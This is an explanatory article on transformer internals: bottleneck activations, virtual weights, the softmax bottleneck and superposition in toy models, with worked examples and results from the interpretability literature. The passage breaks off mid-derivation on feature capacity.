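# Bottleneck activations, superposition and circuit interference as limits on what transformers learn

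## Transformers, circuits and three ways training can be limited

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments and predicts the next one. Most large language models have this design. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the left-to-right version as standard for OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Inside a transformer, dozens of layers pass information to one another through a vector with far fewer dimensions than there are features, or pieces of information, to store in it. Researchers call this vector a bottleneck activation. Superposition is the packing of more features into the vector than it has dimensions, and interference is the disturbance that results when features share dimensions. All three limit what a transformer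 learns, though not always in the same way.

The ideas come mostly from two papers by researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed transformers with at most two layers and introduced much of the vocabulary. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks on synthetic data whose features were known in advance. The vocabulary is still used in Sawant and Krejčí's (2026) review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, which explains the transformer through its residual stream and treats superposition as the central obstacle to interpreting transformers.

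The practical motive for studying superposition is to understand what a model represents. Elhage and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that someone who could list every feature a model represents would be much closer to showing that it has no circuit of a certain kind, such as one for deceiving users. They point out that making this list would be easy if each feature had its own neuron, which is often not the case.

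### How a transformer computes

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the 2021 paper's models). An embedding matrix, W_E, holds one vector for each token. A token's vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

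Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back:

x_{i+1} = x_i + layer(x_i)

Here x_i is the stream before layer i. "Reading" means multiplying the stream by a matrix of learned weights, and "writing" means adding a vector to it. No layer overwrites what came before, so the stream after n layers is a plain sum:

x_n = x_0 + layer_0(x_0) + layer_1(x_1) + … + layer_{n−1}(x_{n−1})

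Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. At the end, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the final stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Since W_U is linear, it can multiply each term of the sum separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* to measure how much each component adds directly to the score of the predicted token. The x_0 term goes straight from embedding to unembedding. It contains no information about earlier words, so it can only contribute information about which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

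Models normalise the residual stream before each layer. This complicates the linear description, because normalisation rescales the vector by an amount that depends on the vector itself. Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of the normalisation into the neighbouring weights and treat the rescaling as a varying multiplier. The linear description still holds, but contributions that pass through different layers become harder to compare.

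Attention layers move information between token positions. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel, and a head has two separable parts. The query-key part sets where information comes from: it computes a score between the current position and every position up to and including it, and softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The output-value part sets what moves: it multiplies the stream at each of those positions by a matrix, and the head adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. In symbols, the head's output at position i is

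Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

where j runs over the positions up to i, A_ij is the attention weight and W_OV is the output-value matrix. A head works through a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so it can carry only a small part of what the stream holds.

MLP layers work on one position at a time. An MLP layer is a row of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes that sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

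### Features, circuits and what training minimises

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a word being plural, the text being in French, or the sentence being about a particular politician. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. If features have strengths f₁, f₂, f₃, … and directions d₁, d₂, d₃, …, the network represents them together as the vector f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, and a later layer can estimate a feature's strength by projecting this vector onto the feature's direction. Word embeddings gave early support for this model, since the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The model is still a hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it "isn't a trivial claim". They also work with three definitions of a feature rather than committing to one.

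Features in the residual stream are described as directions rather than single coordinates because the stream's coordinates have no special role. If we rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model's outputs would be identical. But the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons, though they often don't.

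A feature is sparse if it is inactive on most inputs, meaning that the probability p that it is active is small. Language is full of very sparse features. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example, since a language model has learned about some of them even though they presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens.

A circuit is a set of weights that computes some features or outputs from others. Usage varies slightly, and one common approach, described in the survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), treats heads and neurons as the nodes of a graph and the connections between them as its edges. The best-known circuit in transformers joins two attention heads. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada". A head in an early layer has already written, at each position, which token came just before it. A head in a later layer matches the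 current "Ada" against these records, attends to "Lovelace" because the token before it was "Ada", and raises the logit of "Lovelace". Elhage and colleagues named the later head an induction head and found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

Nobody designs these circuits. They come out of training, which adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a language model the loss is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next). Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and takes a small step downhill:

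θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the list of slopes) and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The parameter norm, ‖θ‖, is the root of the sum of squared weights. It measures how large the weights are overall. Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step, and in the simplest case it amounts to adding a penalty to the loss, so that training minimises

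L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

This sum is the objective, and λ sets how heavily the norm counts. The penalty has gradient λθ, so each update first multiplies every weight by (1 − αλ) and then takes the usual gradient step on the loss. Most language models are trained with a more elaborate optimiser than plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's step according to the past size of its gradients. If the penalty is part of Adam's loss, it is rescaled too, so it has less effect on weights with a history of large gradients. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced a variant, AdamW, that applies the decay outside the rescaling, so every weight shrinks by the same fraction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as typical for language models.

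### Three reasons a circuit can be missing

A trained transformer may lack a circuit that would improve its predictions for one of three reasons. A model of that size might be unable to express the circuit with any setting of its weights. It might be able to express the circuit but have a lower training objective without it. Or the objective might be lower with the circuit, but gradient descent might not reach weights that implement it.

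A made-up network small enough to solve by hand shows all three limits. Let x be a number that is +1 on most tokens and −1 on a fraction p of them. The network should output |x|, the absolute value of x. It consists of ReLU neurons, each of which multiplies x by an input weight w, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output weight a. There is no constant term, so the network cannot simply output 1 every time. The loss is the average squared error.

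One neuron cannot do the task, even with more data or longer training, because it outputs zero at x = −1 if w is positive and at x = +1 if w is negative.

With two neurons an exact solution exists, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Whether training should find it now depends on the penalty. Take the neuron for negative inputs, and give it input weight −s and output weight s (equal sizes are the cheapest way to get a given output). At x = −1 it outputs s². Its two weights add 2s² to the squared norm, which costs λs², so its share of the objective is

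p(1 − s²)² + λs²

The minimum is at s² = 1 − λ/(2p) if p is greater than λ/2, and at s = 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.1, the cutoff is p = 5%. If negative inputs make up 2% of tokens, a neuron at full strength would remove 0.02 of error but add 0.1 of penalty, so the best weights leave it out, even though including it would lower the loss before the penalty. At 20%, the best weights keep the neuron at three quarters of full strength.

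Now keep p at 20%, where the objective does favour the second neuron, and start training with all four weights at +0.5. At x = −1 both neurons output zero, and the ReLU is flat there, so those tokens contribute nothing at all to the gradient. The positive tokens strengthen both neurons until the two of them share the positive case. If the steps are small, neither input weight ever changes sign. Training settles at an objective of about 0.30 when about 0.18 was available. Had one input weight started at −0.5, the same procedure would have found the better solution. (A large network has thousands of neurons and random starting weights, so a dead end this complete is much less likely there.)

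Published experiments contain a case of each kind. The expressibility case comes from Elhage and colleagues, who found what they call bugs in one-layer models without MLPs. In these models, an attention head determines how strongly "in" or "at" attends back to "keep" separately from which words "keep" then makes more likely. A single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Two heads could handle the phrases separately, so the limit comes from the model's size and applies when no spare head is available.

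The 2022 paper gives an example of a limit set by what the objective favours. A network must compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features are always active, the trained network represents the two most important and drops the other three. When the features are sparse, the same architecture learns to represent more of them. Weights that represent extra features exist in both cases, but sparsity determines whether using them lowers the loss.

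Some incidental evidence that training can fail to reach the best weights comes from Elhage and colleagues. To make clear diagrams of a network with ten features and five neurons, they trained each version 1,000 times and kept the run with the lowest loss. They report that the typical result was often similar to the best one. Still, ordinary training from a random start did not reliably find the best weights even in a network this small, and there is no obvious reason why larger networks would be exempt.

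A circuit's absence from a trained model doesn't by itself show which of the three limits is responsible. Researchers can show that the circuit is expressible by writing down weights that implement it. They can then compare the objective at those weights and at the trained ones to see which solution scores better. If the hand-built weights score better but repeated training from fresh starting points still misses them, gradient descent is the limiting factor. Researchers can run all of these tests in toy models, but they can rarely do even the first in a large language model, because nobody knows how to write most of its circuits by hand.

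The distinction between "favoured" and "reached" is also slightly less clear with AdamW. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is part of the objective. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that for optimisers that rescale each weight's gradient separately, no value of λ in the penalty reproduces the steps of true weight decay. If the rescaling stayed fixed, the decay would match a modified penalty that counts weights with large typical gradients more heavily, but in practice the rescaling changes at every step. For a model trained with AdamW, "the objective is lower without this circuit" is therefore an approximation, and part of the preference for small weights comes from the optimiser.

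## Bottleneck activations

Elhage and colleagues define a bottleneck activation as a vector with fewer dimensions than the activations it connects. Their main example is the residual stream, which is much narrower than the MLP layers but is the only path through which neurons in one MLP layer can affect those in the next. The stream also connects every earlier layer to every later one, so at any point it may hold information for many different pairs of layers.

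The residual stream also fits the definition relative to the model's input and output, since it lies between a one-hot vector for the current token and a vector of logits, both with one entry per vocabulary item.

Inside an attention head, the value vector is a bottleneck. It is a short vector that the head computes from the stream at one position and carries to another. Elhage and colleagues note that models sometimes move more information by giving a second head the same attention pattern. Their only examples of bottleneck activations are the stream and the value vectors, but a head's query and key vectors also fit the definition. The head computes its attention scores from queries and keys alone, so any information in the stream that influences where the head attends has to fit into these short vectors.

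Bottleneck activations are different from the better-known "information bottleneck" in learning theory, which is a trade-off in which a representation should keep as much information as possible about the target and as little as possible about the input. A bottleneck activation has a limited number of dimensions, which limits how many quantities a later layer can read out independently by multiplying with a matrix. This doesn't by itself limit information measured in bits, since even one number could encode a whole book if it had enough decimal places.

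An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. The toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions works this way. A transformer isn't trained to reproduce its input, so its residual stream only needs to preserve the parts of the neurons' output that later layers use.

### GPT-2 small in numbers

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is small and well studied. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each of its 12 layers has 3,072 neurons and 12 attention heads, with 64 dimensions per head.

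| What uses the stream | Number | Per stream dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 48 |
| Dimensions of head outputs (144 heads × 64) | 9,216 | 12 |
| Vocabulary tokens | 50,257 | 65 |

Halfway through the network, 24 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream and another 24 per dimension have yet to read from it. The ratio is higher in deeper networks. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a 50-layer transformer, which has 100 neurons per dimension on each side of its midpoint. These ratios don't measure how much information must pass through the stream at one time, because many neurons may be close to inactive on any given token.

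### Virtual weights and their rank

No weight in a transformer directly connects a neuron in one MLP layer to a neuron in another, but we can calculate what the connection amounts to. Let a be the list of 3,072 activations in an early MLP layer. The layer adds W_out a to the stream, where W_out is a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns. A later MLP layer multiplies the stream by W_in, which has 3,072 rows and 768 columns. Its neurons therefore receive

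W_in(… + W_out a + …) = … + (W_in W_out) a + …

Elhage and colleagues call the entries of W_in W_out virtual weights. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the direction neuron i reads and the direction neuron j writes. It gives the strength of the direct connection from j to i, ignoring normalisation and any route through the layers between them.

The product has 3,072 × 3,072 virtual weights, or about 9.4 million. W_in and W_out together have only about 4.7 million entries, so the virtual weights can't all vary independently. The number of independent choices is only about 4.1 million, because multiplying W_out by any invertible 768 × 768 matrix and W_in by its inverse leaves the product unchanged.

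The restriction is tighter across the whole network. Twelve MLP layers form 66 pairs with about 623 million virtual weights, and about 57 million parameters determine all of them. If training changes one neuron's output direction, that neuron's connections to thousands of later neurons can also change. Some of those connections may be interference weights, which are useless or even harmful.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. W_in W_out has rank at most 768, because everything passes through 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 independent directions of change in the early layer's activations therefore have no direct effect on the later layer.

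Suppose each of the 3,072 early neurons should connect to one partner in the later layer with weight 1 and to every other later neuron with weight 0. This pattern has rank 3,072, so the stream cannot carry it exactly. Within the rank limit, we can still set any single virtual weight to any value, or choose all the incoming weights of any 768 later neurons. We can also approximate the one-partner pattern closely, with every partner weight exactly 1 and unwanted weights typically about 0.03 in size. Whether errors of that size matter depends on how many neurons are active together.

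Nonlinear steps loosen the limit further. For example, 3,072 directions can be spaced evenly around a circle, which takes only two dimensions. Each direction has a larger dot product with itself than with any other, so if only one neuron is active, picking the largest dot product always finds its partner. But the second-largest is smaller by only about two parts in a million, so the network would need enormous weights and very precise arithmetic to tell them apart. A rank limit alone can therefore rule out an exact linear map while still allowing a nonlinear solution with these demanding requirements.

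### Bandwidth and deletion

Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth. Two heads don't interfere with each other if they write to subspaces at right angles to each other. GPT-2 small's stream has room for only 12 such subspaces of 64 dimensions, but the model has 144 heads. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer cancels it. In large models, however, Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves some room for other information.

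If space is scarce, a model could benefit from clearing out information it no longer needs. A ReLU neuron that reads a direction u of length one and writes −u changes the stream x to

x − ReLU(u·x) u

This removes the component of x along u whenever that component is positive. An attention head can do something similar by attending to the current position and writing back the negative of what it reads.

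Elhage and colleagues saw hints of both. Some MLP neurons had input and output weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions. Some heads attended mainly to the current token and had output-value matrices with large negative eigenvalues, so along certain directions they write the reverse of what they read. The researchers suggested that these components perform "memory management", but cautioned that they might delete information only under particular conditions.

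The weights show that these components can erase something, but not that they free up space for later layers. Reversing a direction could equally serve to correct an overconfident prediction. A stronger test would switch off a suspected eraser, check that the old information remained in the stream, and then check whether the later layers that reuse those directions performed worse. Information can also fade without being deleted. Because the model normalises the stream before each layer reads it, later layers can make old information relatively smaller by writing larger vectors.

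### Attention heads and sequence length

For a sequence of n tokens, a head computes an n × n table of attention scores whose rank is at most the head's dimension. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the head has at least n dimensions and the token vectors are linearly independent, its query and key matrices can be chosen to produce any attention pattern for that sequence whose weights are all positive. If the head has fewer than n dimensions, some patterns are impossible.

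The counterexample has two tokens in one dimension, represented by the numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero whatever the weights, so its scores with both tokens are zero and it attends to them equally. It cannot, for example, attend 75% to one and 25% to the other.

This limits what the weights can express, but it matters less in practice than it may seem to. The theorem makes the head as wide as the token vectors, so the counterexample depends as much on narrow token vectors as on a narrow head. The theorem also concerns arbitrary patterns, most of which no model needs to produce. The attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues learned induction heads even though they read up to 2,048 tokens with heads of mostly 64 dimensions.

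Bhojanapalli and colleagues also trained versions of BERT-large, a 24-layer transformer that learns to fill in missing words. Its stream has 1,024 dimensions, which the standard design divides among the heads. The versions with 8, 16 and 32 heads had 128, 64 and 32 dimensions per head, and all had 336 million parameters. Their scores on SQuAD, a question-answering test, were 90.89, 90.61 and 90.45. Most of the pre-training used sequences of 128 tokens, so the decline began about where the theorem would predict, but it totaled less than half a point.

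They then fixed the head size at 128 and narrowed the stream to 512 dimensions. More heads now helped, raising the SQuAD score from 89.6 with 8 heads to 90.95 with 32, about the same as the best BERT-large, which is twice as wide. The extra heads also raised the parameter count from 168 million to 319 million, so some of the improvement may just come from having a larger model. Because both experiments compare trained networks, their results fit an expressibility limit but would look much the same if small heads were merely harder to train.

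The limit is clearer in tasks that need a high-rank score, such as in-context regression, where the prompt contains example inputs with their outputs and the model must predict the output for a new input. A natural method is to weight each example by the dot product of its input with the new one, but a head with fewer dimensions than the input cannot compute this dot product in full. In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025), transformers across a range of sizes failed at the task unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension. Adding heads doesn't straightforwardly fix this, because each head applies its own softmax before the model combines their outputs. The evidence for a limit on the whole network is weaker than for a single head, since several layers might in principle solve the task by another method that training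 didn't find.

### The softmax bottleneck

The unembedding has a rank limit of its own. Take the final stream vectors for N contexts and stack them into a matrix H with N rows and d columns. The model's logits for all of these contexts are

H W_Uᵀ

which has rank at most d, however large the vocabulary is. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, compared this with a matrix A that holds the true log-probability of every token in every context. Softmax gives the same probabilities if we add a constant to all the logits of one context, and such shifts change the rank by at most one. So if d is less than rank(A) − 1, the model must give wrong probabilities in at least one context, no matter how good its earlier layers are.

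The theorem is correct, but it limits language models only if A has a high rank, and nobody can observe A. Yang and colleagues argued that the rank is high because language depends so strongly on context. The word "north" is often followed by "korea" in an article on international politics, but not in a textbook on American domestic history. The researchers found it implausible that a few hundred basic patterns, added and subtracted in different amounts, could account for all such differences.

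To test this, "Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" replaced the single softmax with a mixture, in which the model computes several probability distributions for the next word and averages them. The logarithm of an average is not a linear function of the hidden vectors, so the rank limit disappears. The paper's models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, but they had the same output layer as a transformer.

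On Penn Treebank, a dataset with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the standard model's log-probabilities had rank 400, equal to its width. A mixture of 15 softmaxes raised the rank to 9,981 and lowered test perplexity (e raised to the average loss, so lower is better) from 58.95 to 55.97. Part of this gain did not need a higher rank, since a control model that kept the rank limit by averaging the hidden vectors before a single softmax reached 57.55. On a second dataset, WikiText-2, the control was slightly worse than the standard model (65.98 against 65.40), while the mixture improved to 63.33.

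Two further checks support the expressibility explanation. On a dataset of a billion words, where overfitting is unlikely, the mixture lowered test perplexity from 42.77 to 37.10 and also lowered training perplexity, so it was fitting the language better and not just generalising better. In models that predict single characters, where the vocabulary is too small for the rank limit to restrict the model, the mixture didn't help. Measured rank is a crude measure, though, because it counts even components barely larger than rounding error.

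More recent theory suggests that the limit is milder. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, report that even a random output matrix lets a model give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the top candidates. Godey and Artzi (2026) proved in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough for the single most likely token, whatever the vocabulary size. The softmax bottleneck therefore mainly restricts the probabilities of the many unlikely tokens, which matter less for most uses of a model.

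### The output layer during training

A narrow output layer might hurt a model even when the model can express the right answer. Some evidence comes from small models that get worse as training continues. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, studied Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In the models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss began to rise late in training. The 160-million-parameter model scored 79.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at its last.

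The decline coincided with a change in the output matrix. In small models, the strengths of its different directions gradually evened out, and then one direction abruptly came to dominate. Godey and colleagues attribute the decline to the softmax bottleneck. But a limit on what the network can express cannot by itself explain a rising loss, because the same network had better weights earlier in training. Training failed to keep those weights, though the narrow output may well have caused that failure.

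They also tested expressibility more directly by freezing several pretrained models and training new output matrices of limited rank on top, using about 150 million tokens. Performance worsened noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, is below this threshold. However, the pretrained models had learned their hidden vectors with a wider output layer, so a model trained with a narrow one from the start might organise its hidden vectors better.

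Godey and colleagues separately estimated how many dimensions language needs by tabulating which token followed each sequence of four tokens. A low-rank approximation of this table with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. However, in the Pythia model they examined, even a poor approximation of the output matrix could give acceptable predictions. They also acknowledge that their theoretical bound connecting rank to loss is not particularly strong.

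Godey and Artzi's *Lost in Backpropagation* measures how much of the gradient is lost at the output matrix. For one prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the list of predicted probabilities, one per vocabulary item, with 1 subtracted at the correct token. To train the earlier layers, backpropagation (the procedure that calculates gradients layer by layer) multiplies this list by the output matrix. The result has only one entry per dimension of the residual stream. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, Godey and Artzi found that the lost part's norm was 95–99% of the original gradient's.

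The surviving part of the gradient is still roughly 14–31% as long as the original, because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles and their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. The lost part corresponds to changes in the logits that no change in the final stream vector could produce while the output matrix stays fixed. The earlier layers still receive their correct gradient, but the best step available to them is much worse than one that could change every logit freely. When Godey and Artzi compared the two kinds of step at equal size, the unrestricted step was orders of magnitude more efficient at lowering the loss.

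To measure the effect in practice, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All eight had the same 4,096-dimensional transformer, but their output matrices had ranks from 32 to 4,096. The model with the highest rank needed only 700 million tokens to match the final loss of the lowest, about a sixteenth of the data. Even between ranks 2,048 and 4,096, average scores on downstream tests differed by 0.55 points. A lower rank restricts both what a model can express and its gradients, and this experiment alone cannot separate the two effects. Ranks above 1,000 made little difference in the frozen models, but the differences persisted at higher ranks when the whole network trained through the narrow layer. This suggests that the restricted gradients may contribute, though the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and amounts of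 data.

Godey and Artzi designed another experiment to remove expressibility as a factor. They invented a language, SpamLang, in which every sequence is a single symbol repeated. A transformer can represent the solution with any vocabulary size. They trained networks with 576-dimensional streams on 41 million tokens of SpamLang, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. With 16,384 symbols, a sample from the trained model repeated its starting symbol perfectly, but with 131,072, training didn't converge properly at any learning rate they tried.

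SpamLang has a near-perfect solution with far lower loss, so gradient descent clearly failed to reach good weights, at least within that amount of training. The cause is less certain. Because the total number of tokens was fixed, each symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary but only about 300 times in the largest. Some of the difficulty may come from having fewer examples of each symbol rather than from compressed gradients.

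If the output layer impedes gradients, giving them a path around it should help. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), Godey and Artzi added a second output path that can assign probability directly to tokens already in the context. This path compares the current position with earlier ones, much as an attention head does, and the model learns how much to rely on it. They trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, the modified model with ordinary attention reached the standard model's final loss 1.25 times faster. At the smallest size, the improvements were 15 to 40 times larger than the variation between random seeds.

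The new path also makes it easier for the model to copy tokens, and about 60% of the tokens in the training text had appeared earlier in the context. A faster model therefore does not prove that gradients were the problem. Godey and Artzi still attribute most of the gain to the gradient path, citing targeted interventions, and they found that the modified models also improved on tokens they did not copy. These models relied on fewer induction heads than the standard ones, which suggests that the output layer's design affects which circuits form in earlier layers.

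## Superposition and interference between features

A nonlinear layer can get around the rank limit on a bottleneck activation if most of the features stored there are zero most of the time. The network can then store extra features in overlapping directions, but this causes some errors when several of them are active together. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied this trade-off in a network small enough to analyse in detail.

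### The toy model

Let d be the number of features and m the smaller number of dimensions. The network compresses a list of feature values, x, into the vector h = Wx and then tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has m rows and d columns, and its i-th column, w_i, is the direction that stores feature i. To recover that feature, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction, adds a bias b_i and applies the ReLU. Before the ReLU, the result is

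|w_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) x_j + b_i

The first term is the signal, and the sum over the other features is the feature interference. This interference would be zero if all the directions were at right angles to each other, but at most m directions can be.

The training data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Training minimises the average of

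Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. In a language model, an important feature would be one that improves predictions a lot.

Without the ReLU, the loss is easy to write down. For uncorrelated features with equal importance, mean zero and variance one, its average is

Σ_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, an effect Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit. The second sum is the loss caused by interference.

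Superposition never improves this linear loss. Perfect recovery would require WᵀW to equal the d × d identity matrix, but WᵀW has rank at most m. The nearest matrix of that rank has a squared error of d − m. The network can reach the same error by giving m features a dimension each and ignoring the rest, so overlapping directions can't reduce it further. If the features differ in importance, the best linear network keeps the m most important. Sparsity doesn't change this, because a linear network's average squared error depends only on the variances and correlations of the features.

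The ReLU makes sparsity matter because it can remove interference when only one feature is active. If the biases are zero and only feature j is active, every other output i should be zero but receives (w_i·w_j) x_j before the ReLU. The ReLU sets this to zero when the dot product is negative, so only positive dot products cause errors on such inputs. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. It lowers the outputs for active features too, but the network can compensate with longer vectors w_i.

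Inputs with two or more active features are harder, because interference then distorts the readings of active features. As p falls, these inputs become rare much faster than inputs with one active feature, so the network can tolerate more overlap between features.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two equally important features and one dimension. One option is to keep the first feature and drop the second, with W = [1, 0]. The best constant output for the dropped feature is its mean, p/2, which the bias can supply. The remaining error is the feature's variance:

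p/3 − p²/4

The other option is to store both features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and zero bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are exact if at most one feature is active. If both are active, the network reads the larger value too low by the amount of the smaller one, and reads the smaller one as zero. Each output is therefore wrong by the smaller value, whose square averages 1/6. With two outputs, and a probability of p² that both features are active, the error is

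p²/3

Sharing produces less error than dropping a feature if p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 5%, dropping a feature produces an error of 0.0160 and sharing produces 0.0008, about a nineteenth as much.

If one feature has only a fraction I of the other's importance, the network has less to gain from storing it, and sharing still damages the more important feature. Dropping the minor feature now costs I(p/3 − p²/4), while sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing wins if

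p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

For a feature with a tenth of the importance, the cutoff is 16%, and for one with a hundredth it is about 2%.

The cutoff also depends on the values that features take. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the same example with features that are always 0 or 1. Dropping a feature and outputting zero for it gives a loss of p, while sharing gives a loss of 2p², so the cutoff is 1/2. If the network outputs the dropped feature's mean instead, the loss from dropping is only p(1 − p), and the cutoff against the same shared solution falls to 1/3.

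These calculations compare particular weight settings, and others may be better. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, exactly solved the toy model without biases in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. When the features were dense and both were important, he found another solution in which both weights are close to 1/√2, so the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them. With weights of exactly 1/√2, the error is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping one feature, so the crossover with sharing is still 4/7. Training can also adjust the sizes of the weights and biases, which may move the true boundary slightly.

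### When features share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained the two-feature network over a grid, varying the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and p from 100% down to 1%. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram has three regions, where the network ignores the second feature, stores it in superposition, or gives it the whole dimension.

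The formula above roughly describes the region where it is best for two features to share a dimension. At p = 50%, sharing is best only if their importances are within a factor of 1.5 of each other. At p = 10%, the importances can differ by a factor of up to 17.5. Outside that range, it is best for the dimension to represent only the more important feature.

Both the trained and the calculated diagrams had sharp boundaries. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, meaning that a small change in sparsity or importance makes the best weights jump. The jump happens because a separate solution then has the lower loss. The researchers saw similar behaviour with three features in two dimensions, where solutions also differ in which two features share a dimension.

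In a larger network with 20 features and five dimensions, each feature was 70% as important as the one before. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions before the most important ones did.

When all features were equally important, they formed regular shapes. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, with different shapes in orthogonal subspaces. The arrangements resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in chemistry, which is to find how electrons on a sphere spread out as they repel each other. Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was at least partly specific to their toy model.

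Features in real text are correlated, which affects which ones can share dimensions with little interference. Elhage and colleagues tested this by making some features always active together and others never active together. Networks tended to place features that occur together at right angles and features that exclude each other in opposite directions. When there was too little room to keep correlated features at right angles, the networks placed them close together, so that their interference was positive. With even less room, the networks merged correlated features into a single direction that represented their sum.

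This could make interference in language models much smaller than the total overlap between features would suggest. For example, the features active in a legal text might be almost at right angles to each other but overlap heavily with features for cooking. A researcher who studied only legal text could then miss most of the superposition.

### Feature capacity

Dimensions can be treated as a budget that a network divides among features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

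C_i = (w_i·w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

The sum includes j = i, so a feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Overlap lowers the capacity, and an ignored feature has a capacity of 0. A feature's capacity is 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle, and 2/5 in a regular pentagon. If features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, C_i is also the squared correlation between x_i and its linear reading, w_i·h, so a capacity of 1/2 means this reading can explain half of the feature's variance.

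The capacities add up to at most m. To see why, let S = WWᵀ and let S⁺ be its inverse on the span of the features. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives C_i ≤ w_iᵀS⁺w_i, and the right-hand sides add up to the rank of S, which is at most m. Five features arranged as a regular pentagon in a plane reach this limit, since each has capacity 2/5 and 5 × 2/5 = 2.

The best way to divide capacity among features depends on whether returns diminish. If each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the last, the network should spread capacity so that the marginal gains are equal across features. If returns increase, each feature should get either a full dimension or nothing.

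Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that squares m weighted sums of its inputs and adds up the results. Its task is to output Σ_i v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. For independent features with mean zero and variance one, the average loss at the best bias is

(κ − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)²

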